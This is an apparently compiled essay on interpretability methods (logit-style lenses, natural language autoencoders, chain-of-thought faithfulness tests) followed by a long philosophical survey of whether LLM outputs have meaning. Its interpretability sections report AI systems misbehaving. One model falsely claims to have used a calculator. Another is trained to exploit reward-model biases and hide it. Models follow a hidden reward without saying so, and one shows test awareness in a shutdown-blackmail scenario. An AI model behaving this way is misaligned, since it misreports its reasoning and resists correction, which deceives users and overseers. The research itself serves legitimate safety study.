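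Dehaene and Naccache compare this gap with "choice blindness" in people. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the original experiment. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the faces before asking for reasons. Many participants did not notice the swap and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. A later study found that people do not simply invent such reports, but also draw on real evidence from the decision. The researchers could tell which reports were wrong only because they had a separate record of each choice. For a language model, the internal states can serve as that record.

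### An objection that never reaches the text

A model's text can also leave out something its internal states contain. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then wrote the start of its reply, committing it to the option it had rejected, and let it continue. Immediately after "Option A" or "Option B", the Jacobian lens showed the word "BUT". The word appeared much more weakly in the base model, and also in the post-trained model when the opening chose its preferred option.

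The text rarely showed disagreement. In 88 per cent of cases the model argued for the option it had rejected, and in 11 per cent it ended its turn. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences. When the opening instead contained a factual mistake, such as the wrong capital city, or gave someone an obviously unsuitable preference, the model corrected it or ended its turn in nearly every case, and argued for it only 3 per cent of the time.

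Someone who read only the text would therefore usually infer the wrong preference. It is less certain that "BUT" is an objection. The word might only mark a contradiction that the model is about to write, but it was weaker after factual mistakes, which the model usually did correct, so an unvoiced objection is more plausible. However, the experiment reads the state without altering it, so it cannot show whether the state affects what the model writes. Butlin and colleagues find the result striking as possible evidence that models have experiences that feel bad, but add that merely thinking something is bad does not itself feel bad.

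### How closely does written reasoning match the computation?

Unlike an explanation written after the answer, a chain of thought contains steps that the model can use to reach the answer. Researchers call a chain faithful when it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues found both faithful and unfaithful chains in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's attribution graph showed that it found the square root of 0.64 by using the square root of 64, as it had written. It could not compute the cosine of 23,423, but it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph suggested that it had guessed. When a user suggested an answer to another problem, the model tailored its written steps to reach that answer.

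Checking thousands of answers with attribution graphs takes too much work, so researchers usually alter the text or the prompt instead. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four tests from earlier work by Lanham and colleagues. Researchers ask for the answer without any reasoning, insert mistakes into the reasoning, paraphrase it, or replace it with meaningless filler. Suppose a model writes that 4 + 17 is 21, doubles this to get 42, and adds 7 to get 49. If we change 21 to 31 and the model then answers 69, it is using the written number. If it still answers 49, it does not depend on that step.

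These tests show whether the model depends on the text, not whether the text describes the computation. Claude Opus 4.5 can do this sum without writing anything, and 21 and then 42 appear in its internal states. A written chain with the same numbers could describe the steps accurately and still fail the tests, because the model does not need it.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. A model's training predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. The paper also cites work in which training models only to give correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. There is also evidence that mistakes in the written steps stop affecting the answer about 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the chain, which suggests that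 the answer is already fixed by then.

Another common test puts a hint about the answer in the prompt and checks whether the model reports using it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models did so in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. This figure should not be compared directly with the scores for the 12 models, because failing to report a hint and ignoring a written step are different failures. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the chain as well as the model. It also cites a study in which reasoning models were much more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, but that study used only one kind of hint and one multiple-choice test.

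Some newer methods look at internal states directly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) has a model answer once immediately and once after a chain of thought, then checks whether both answers rely on the same internal features. This test could count a useful chain as unfaithful, because writing out the steps may lead the model to a better method than it uses when answering immediately. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares the text with the J-space as the chain unfolds. On TruthfulQA, the text and the J-space changed in more similar ways when the chain was faithful, particularly near its end. But the paper represents the text by how often each token occurs, so a chain could match the internal states in topic and still misstate how one step led to the next.

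### Turning a state into sentences

A lens gives only a list of words. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that produces sentences instead. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbaliser takes a state h from one layer of the model under study and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to produce the original state. If its attempt is ĥ, training minimises

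loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives h in place of a token's embedding. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, and a learned linear map with a constant added turns its last state into ĥ. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error directly. It adjusts the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they led to a small error.

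The researchers score the result by the share of variance explained:

share = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of states from their mean)

If states lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the average squared error of their reconstructions is 0.15, the share of variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached shares between 0.6 and 0.8.

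This objective doesn't require readable English. Without preparation, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of ordinary texts. They had asked Opus to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where each text stops. This stage alone explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. A penalty in later training kept the verbaliser close to the style it had learned. So when a description reads like a report of someone's thoughts, that impression comes partly from the summaries rather than the state.

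### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

Šekrst and Geld distinguish words that identify a state from words that explain what it does. In their example, a description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to recover the state. The rest of the description raises the score only if it makes the reconstruction more accurate, whether or not it is true.

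Suppose states lie along a line and the true state is at 10. The word list alone gives a reconstruction at 9. Adding the true description "the model is softening bad news" moves it to 9.2, while adding the false description "the model is estimating the reader's social class" instead moves it to 9.3. The squared errors are 1, 0.64 and 0.49, so the false description gets the best score.

The reconstruction test has some bearing on whether a description is faithful, so Šekrst and Geld go slightly too far when they conclude that it has none. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the model under study, so a description that mentions bad news will tend to produce a state like those the model has when it processes text about bad news. Descriptions that get the topic right should therefore score better on average. But a description can contain all the right topic words and still be wrong about the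 state's role in the computation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time, and the results fit this view. Reconstruction worsened more when they removed true claims than false ones, and more when they removed false claims related to the text than unrelated false ones. Both patterns were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. All these claims were about the text the model was reading, and the researchers do not extend the result to claims about the model's thinking.

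*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses similar evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed a closely related method. Chalnev's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right state from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. But simple linear probes classified the same states better than the descriptions did, and Chalnev took the matching result mostly as a sign that states could be translated into text and back, not that the descriptions were good.

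Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a more extreme possibility, that the two models develop a private code in which words no longer have their ordinary meanings. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely on the words' ordinary meanings, but the sentences could still be false.

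### How often the descriptions are wrong

The same researchers report that verbalisers produce false claims about the text "at a substantial rate". One description of a state from a couplet about a carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention. Such mistakes are usually still related to the subject of the text. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once.

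In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, descriptions contained more unsupported details as training went on, although they also became more useful for predicting what the model would do. The two studies used different models and measures, so both results may be right.

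The paper's proposed remedy, Flow-NLA, addresses a weakness in scoring a single reconstructed state. For example, if each state were a single number, one description might fit states that are −1 or 1 equally often. Another might fit states that are 0 three-quarters of the time, and otherwise −2 or 2 equally often. For both descriptions, the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so they get the same ordinary score. Flow-NLA can distinguish them because it models all the states compatible with a description. In the paper's tests, Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

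Even a method that removed every unsupported detail would leave harder claims unchecked. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates descriptions claim by claim, partly on artificial stories and marketplace scenes where the researchers can calculate exactly what each state contains. By design, it does not test whether a description is right about what the model computes next. A reader can't check an invented motive against the prompt the way they could check an invented white jacket.

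### What one layer leaves out

Each verbaliser reads a single layer. Neuronpedia's public demonstration, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), uses layer 53 of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and layer 41 of a Gemma model with 27 billion. It warns users that the explanations can be incorrect.

A verbaliser's output can depend on which layer it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Its developers had trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during post-training. The model then learned to exploit these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. A verbaliser that read a layer just before the midpoint mentioned reward models and sometimes the Oxford study itself. Verbalisers that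 read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

The difference between layers also suggests that the verbaliser didn't mention the Oxford study purely from memory. A verbaliser that starts as a copy of the model has the model's knowledge in its own weights, so it might mention the study whatever state it is reading. But if memory were the whole explanation, the choice of layer should have made little difference.

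The descriptions also had some practical value. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI agent investigating this model found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it used the descriptions, even without access to the training data. With other interpretability tools, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. Most attempts still failed, so failing to find a hidden motive is weak evidence that a model has none. In a different safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions of the tokens right next to those words showed no such suspicion.

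### Testing a description by editing it

Because the reconstructor turns text into states, researchers can also use it to intervene. In the carrot couplet, the description at the line break suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed a state from each version and added the difference to the model's own state. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the intervention worked only about half the time. Replacing the state outright had no effect in Opus 4.6 but worked consistently in Haiku 3.5 when the researchers used the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

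Another experiment makes it less likely that the edit simply raised the chance of the model saying "mouse". A user asked for an odd number, but a line in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed the description so that even numbers were penalised, odd answers became much more common. They take this as evidence that the description captures what the model believes about its situation.

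Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker interpretation. The edit may act like a new instruction in the prompt, so the state could represent the task's rules or a leaning towards certain answers instead of a belief. The experiment shows that the state influences the choice, but not which of these it represents, since all three would produce the same change. The result is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

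### What the reader has to add

A verbaliser can describe a state in a full sentence, such as "the model is recalling that spiders have eight legs", whereas a lens readout might list only "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how they are related. But the verbaliser may have added the relation because it is plausible, so the reader still has to treat it as a hypothesis about the model.

How a reader interprets the lens's output also depends on what they already know. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for interpretability research and received fabricated results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. Claude ignored them in its reply and described invented research progress instead. At a token within the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". A reader who knows that a prompt injection is text planted to manipulate a model can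 join two of these words and infer that Claude took the results for an attack, but other readers might see only unrelated words.

Nanda had not thought of this explanation on first reading the case, and considers it strong evidence that the lens can suggest useful hypotheses. But Nanda expects many false positives, some from the lens and some from people misreading it. At some tokens the lens's top words make no sense to anyone, so it is tempting to build a story from the tokens where they make sense.

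Anthropic's researchers advise people to read descriptions for their themes and to confirm any finding by another method. Šekrst and Geld object that findings are hardest to confirm where confirmation matters most. Researchers can check an explanation of a rhyme by changing the rhyme, but if a model is hiding an aim, nobody has a record of the aim to compare with the description. Even so, rival explanations of a hidden state often predict different behaviour, and researchers can test those predictions by intervening.

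### One readout, two interpretations

In a simulated safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads company emails and has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down. Early in the prompt, the lens shows "fake" and "fictional". The model may have recognised that it is being tested, or the state may only reflect that the text looks contrived, which could also happen with an artificial-looking request from a real user.

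Results from Claude Opus 4.6 do not settle whether its internal states track being tested or only the artificial style of test prompts. Verbaliser descriptions showed signs of test awareness in 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive coding and on 26 per cent of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracked only artificial style would change in the same way, because realistic prompts also look less contrived.

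Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for "fake", "fictional" and 26 related words and word fragments from the state in Sonnet 4.5. The share of replies in which the model stated that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180. In most of the other replies, the model still refused on ethical grounds. These directions evidently help restrain the model, but the result fits both interpretations. Nanda adds that removing the directions might have worked partly by stopping the model from writing that the scenario was a test, since what it writes affects what it does next.

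To tell the two interpretations apart, researchers need texts that look contrived but are not tests. They could collect real requests full of placeholder names and template phrases, average the model's states on them, and subtract its average state on natural-looking requests to get a direction for contrived style. They would then run two versions of the blackmail test, one with this style direction removed and the other with only the parts of the "fake" and "fictional" directions at right angles to it removed. The model would have to choose an action without writing any reasoning, which would address Nanda's concern. Removing random directions of the same size would provide a baseline.

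If the state only registers style, removing the style direction should make blackmail more common, and removing the remainder should have little effect. If the model has recognised a test, removing the remainder should still make blackmail more common. If both removals made blackmail more common, that would suggest that the model represents style and testing separately and that both representations reduce blackmail. If neither removal had an effect, the original result may have depended on the words that the ablation kept the model from writing.

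## Whether the reader supplies the meaning of a model's text

Someone who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" in a lens readout has to work out how the words are related. Some linguists and philosophers think people do much more than this whenever they read a model's text, because the text means nothing until somebody interprets it. Researchers are divided on the closely related question of whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that it could.

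People in this debate often use "meaning" for different things, as anotherpanacea notes in *Denotation Without Answerability*. A sentence can mean one thing in English when the speaker meant another. Likewise, a model's sentence might mean something even if the model means nothing by it. Most of the recent arguments are about the meaning of the sentence.

### Words without a world

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that no system can learn meaning from form alone. Form is the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning connects them to what speakers want to communicate. *To Dissect an Octopus* retells their thought experiment, in which two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other text messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually answers in place of one islander. It manages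 small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never encountered sticks or bears.

A current model would give sensible advice about bears and sticks, because people have written a lot about both. This weakens the story as a prediction, but Bender and Koller could reply that only the islander connects the advice to a real bear. Their argument is mainly about what a system can learn. Bender and colleagues made the claim about readers in 2021, when they wrote that the meaning people find in a model's text "is an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language".

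Benzon (2023), in *The issue of meaning in large language models (LLMs)*, makes a similar point by imagining replacing every word in a huge collection of texts with a coloured dot, using one colour for each word, and training a transformer on the strings of dots. The model would continue a string of dots as well as a language model continues a sentence. In Benzon's view, the dots have no meaning, and the reader's brain supplies it when someone turns them back into words. This is similar to how language models work, since they receive each token as an ID number rather than as a written word.

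Benzon separates a word's relations to other words from its "adhesion", the link between a concept and the world. The dots keep only the relations. One commenter objected that the dots would still carry information about the world, because people write "The man rode the horse" more often than "The horse rode the man". Another said that people in a different world who knew no English would probably work out most of the language, and many facts about our world, if they were given everything ever written in English. Benzon replied that they would rely mostly on relations between words.

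The dots show that a reader needs to know a code, but they don't show that there is no meaning to decode. A letter in cipher has a meaning even when nobody can read it, because of how its writer produced it. Whether a model's text has meaning in the same way depends on what gives words their meaning.

### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a sentence has a literal meaning only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

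Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what the object is and assumes she means the sports equipment. They expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, so her intention must have helped to determine what "bat" meant. Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing either woman's glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that if a model wrote this with no intention, there would be no fact about who was wearing whose glasses.

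In their view, even words that seem unambiguous need intentions, because the same string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages and something has to connect it to the conventions of one of them. These intentions can be implicit, so Sita does not have to think about the rules of English. It is enough that a thought containing her concept of the animal leads to the sentence.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even implicit intentions. They argue that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whatever it means, that training rewards only correct prediction, and that the same architecture can process proteins or brain scans. The claim about "bat" is true only of the starting embedding, because later layers add context. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) cites studies showing that models represent different senses of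 a word differently. A model could therefore have something that plays the role of Sita's two concepts, but this does not show that either state is about animals.

anotherpanacea adds that a description of neurons firing would not mention intentions either, yet people have them. Their absence from a low-level description of a model therefore proves little.

If a model's text is meaningless, we need to explain why it is useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give it an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote it. When someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a model answers that a bat can, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because only that meaning answers the question. On this view, a reader who took it to mean the sports equipment would learn nothing, but strictly speaking would not have misunderstood the model.

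### Meaning inherited from human text

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that a word's history can make it refer to something. Suppose ants in the sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student called Luke texts the same sentence after first coming across the name in a short article that credits Peano with Gödel's proof. Luke knows nothing true about Peano beyond trivialities such as the name, but he has still said something false about Peano, because his use of the name goes back through other people's use to Peano. The ants have said nothing, because their pattern has no such history. The names in a model's training text also go back to their bearers through people's use, so the model might refer to Peano without any experience of him.

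Whether a model's words refer to things depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way. Mandelkern and Linzen take its ordinary-looking use of language as some evidence that it does, but they do not claim to have proved it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a word's history of use is not enough. In an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. When that person calls the aardvark "Napoleon", the name no longer refers to the emperor, so speakers apparently have to intend to use a name as others do.

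Millière and Buckner describe Koch's reply that a model's design can replace this intention, because developers build models to reproduce patterns of human use. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects this reply because, it argues, training uses texts only as data about which words follow which. The essay still holds that the names a model produces can refer, because the model's designers intended it to produce true sentences. Similarly, a bank's automatic email to "Samuel" refers to one customer even if no employee has that customer in mind. The essay bases its account of training partly on ChatGPT's description of itself, which is weak evidence because models' explanations of their own processing can be wrong.

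Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* whether a model's text could have meaning even if the model has no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopied biography of Shakespeare refers to him even if the copier ran by accident, because someone wrote the original. But models also write new sentences. To explain how these could have meaning, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another from its data. The sentence "Plato was born in 1564" is new and false, but it has meaning because its words come from human text and the program reliably preserves the grammar that joins them.

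A program that chose each word at random might also write a perfect sentence, but only by luck, as wind might blow sand into letters. Reliable grammar is not enough either, because nonsense can be grammatical. Lederman and Mahowald therefore suggest that a model must be sensitive to whether text is intelligible, that is, whether someone could understand it by the conventions of the language.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that models are sensitive to what words mean. They imagine a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of its texts were the same, a model trained on it would have the same weights. Such a case is hard to construct, because what people write depends on what their words mean. If "bat" meant a kind of fish, people would write that bats swim. To keep the texts the same, the world or people's beliefs would have to differ as well.

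### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald raise a more serious problem for their own account. In one test, GPT-4 had to invent a new name for a historical figure and describe that person, and it wrote about "Marion Starlight", a French revolutionary involved in the Committee of Public Safety who died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it cannot have inherited that reference from human text, because nobody had used it for him.

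The simplest explanation would be that the model intended to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald say that anyone who accepts interpretationism can give this explanation. Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, and it does not require the system to be conscious.

Stone and Stojnić think that the name can refer to Robespierre without any such intention. If a friend played the same game and wrote the same description while trying to describe another revolutionary, Paul Barras, the text would still be about Robespierre, because that is who it describes. This argument is convincing when the text describes someone in detail, but it helps less with a new name that comes with no description.

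Another approach is to look at what people must do to keep a name in use. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) applies Gareth Evans's account of naming, in which some people use a name because they know its bearer and others rely on those people. On this account, a model could use existing names meaningfully by relying on people who know the bearers, but it could not be one of the people relied on. This fits "Peano" well, but it fits less well when a model draws a frog out of text characters and names it, because nobody else knows that frog better than the model does.

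### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) deny that meaning has to start with reference. Concepts such as "justice" or "perpetual motion machine" refer to no clear object in the world, and their meaning seems to come from how they relate to other concepts. Because people use these relations when they write, a model could learn them from text.

This would give a model the relations that Benzon describes, but critics doubt that relations are enough for meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point to an electrical gate that switches on only when both its inputs are on. It has the same structure as the word "and", but does not mean "and". Millière and Buckner add that if a concept's meaning depends on all its relations, changing any part of the network threatens to change every meaning in it. They also note that Ned Block's original version of the theory included links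 to the senses and to behaviour, which a model trained only on text lacks.

### The same theory for people and chatbots

Stone and Stojnić identify three claims that cannot all be true: that chatbots' text is meaningful, that meaningful text requires intentions to communicate, and that chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first. Stone and Stojnić reject the second because they think it is false even of people. If someone tries to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "rats", they have said something false about rats, although they never intended to mention them.

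Stone and Stojnić hold that the word a speaker uses is whichever one the speech process selects from the speaker's mental vocabulary. This process is automatic and can go wrong. The selected word gets its meaning through a history of use that goes back to whoever coined it. This view could also explain Sita's false sentence, because the process selected the word for the animal. Stone and Stojnić argue that models learn and select words in a way similar enough to human speakers for their output to count as English.

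They also think that rules of language determine what pronouns refer to, citing the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". People find it odd, as if the speaker had used "her" for Reagan. If listeners were only working out what the speaker probably intended, they would easily choose Thatcher. But such rules don't settle every case. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz is reacting to the tickling and Stanley if the sentence compares two similar acts. Something about how a particular sentence came about still has to determine which of these structures it has.

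Stone and Stojnić stress that it takes little for a text to have meaning. In a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025, ChatGPT claimed "I am actually reading them—every word" about essays it had not opened. Stone and Stojnić argue that this claim can be false only if it has its ordinary meaning. A sceptic could instead say, without contradiction, that the text leads readers to form a false belief, though this description is more roundabout.

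### What readers do with any text

Readers have to interpret a lot in human text too. A sign in the London Underground reads "Dogs must be carried on the escalator". An article in *Communications of the ACM* takes this example from the critic Terry Eagleton, who points out that the words alone could also mean that everyone must find a dog to carry. The article uses Umberto Eco's account of reading to explain how people understand such texts. They draw on the dictionary meanings of words, decide which words refer to the same thing, and choose the meaning that fits the surroundings, so they take the sign to be about this escalator and not one in Paraguay. They also recognise genres and remember other texts, so they expect a fairy tale when they read "once upon a time".

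Eco also thinks readers form an idea of an author, the "Model Author", which need not match the person who wrote the text. When a story by Borges begins "My first recollection of Funes", readers know "I" is a character. The article discusses what author a reader should imagine behind a chatbot's reply, and suggests developers should disclose more about training texts and human feedback to help readers decide.

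Readers might use all of Eco's steps to recover a meaning that already exists, just as a detective does a lot of work to identify a murderer but does not decide who is guilty. So none of this shows that readers create the meaning of a text. Sceptics about models must also claim that a model's text has no meaning to recover.

Hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, gives authors less control over meaning. *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on Paul Ricœur's view that a written text becomes independent of its author's intentions and that readers interpret it in their own situations. Razeghi treats a model's output as a "candidate reading", which a person has to compare with alternatives and with the supporting passages. Razeghi uses the term "interpretive misplacement" for treating such a reading as settled. For example, a lawyer might accept a model's fluent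 account of a statute without asking which other interpretations a court could defend. Making these comparisons is useful whether or not the output already has a literal meaning.

### Four jobs in reading one reply

Suppose a user tells a model that Sita is moving her savings this morning and having a picnic by the river this afternoon, then asks "Is the bank safe?" The model replies "Yes, I think the bank is safe". A reader has to recognise what the words mean, work out what they refer to here, judge whether the reply is true, and decide whether it expresses anyone's view.

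The theories disagree most about what "bank" means in a model's reply. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the model has no intentions, so nothing makes the word mean a riverbank or a financial company unless the reply borrows its meaning from the user's question. Mandelkern and Linzen's appeal to history narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, since English has used "bank" for both. Lederman and Mahowald's requirement doesn't settle it either, because the reply is intelligible with both meanings. For Stone and Stojnić, the meaning depends on which word the model selected, and in a conceptual-role theory it depends on whether the model's state is connected to floods or to deposits, so in both cases the reader could be wrong about it.

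The reader also needs the situation to know which bank is meant and what it is safe from. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* distinguishes context, which includes the world people live in, from "co-text", a word's relations to the rest of the text. The savings and the picnic are part of the co-text, so the model can use them, but perhaps only someone at the river knows whether the water has risen since lunch. Rules of language can connect "the bank" to the question, but they cannot show how safe a bank must be for a picnic with small children.

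Whichever theory of meaning is right, the reader still has to judge whether the reply is true. Luke's message about Peano was meaningful but false, and this reply might be too. If the reply has no literal meaning, the reader can still ask whether their interpretation of it is true.

The words "I think" involve the last job, attributing a point of view. Stone and Stojnić would give these words their ordinary meaning, which is that the reply's author has an opinion. That could be false even if the bank is safe. If Lederman and Mahowald's model has no beliefs, the words report no opinion, though an interpretationist might attribute one to the model. The reader therefore has to decide separately whether to trust the claim about the bank and whether to treat the model as holding a view.

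### Where evidence about inner states could matter

Researchers could look for the sense of "bank" inside the model. A lens might show "river" and "flood" at that word, or "money" and "deposit". They could then swap one sense for the other and see whether the model's next sentence changes from flooding to insolvency. That change would support Stone and Stojnić's claim that models select particular words, and give a conceptual-role theory some of the relations it needs. If the model's state did not distinguish the two senses, both theories would have trouble explaining why the reply has one meaning and not the other.

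Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that models lack implicit intentions can also be partly tested. They describe an implicit belief as a set of internal states that correspond to things and vary with their properties, and an implicit intention as a link from such states to behaviour. Swapping "France" for "China" in a model's state provides evidence of links to behaviour, but does not show that the state is about France itself. Their other premise, that literal meaning requires intentions, is about language in general, so human slips of the tongue are relevant to it but discoveries inside a model are not.

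According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that researchers should study models' representations to settle whether models have what grounding is supposed to provide. This is reasonable if grounding is a matter of internal structure. The Othello model, for example, learned to track the board from sequences of moves alone. But Benzon already accepts that models learn relations, so finding more relations would not show that models have the adhesion he says they lack.

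If reference depends on history, a model's internal states alone can't determine what its words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen use Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid its people call "water" has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets could have written the same texts. A model trained on Earth's texts and a model trained on Twin Earth's could then have identical weights, so inspecting them could not reveal that "water" refers to a different liquid in each model's outputs.

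A model's internal states could still help show whether it preserves a word's history. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has only one vector for "Muhammad", so the name might refer to a famous boxer even when the model's output gives a customer also named Muhammad his credit score. If the model's later states reliably distinguish the customer from the boxer, this objection is much weaker.

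Such findings count less against interpretationism, because it bases beliefs and intentions on patterns in behaviour and does not require a particular internal state for each one. If researchers looked for the model's opinion about the bank and failed to find it, that would not refute interpretationism. Even if they found a stable state that tracked the bank's safety and produced the words "I think", Sita's friends would still have to check the river before they put the children's blanket beside it.
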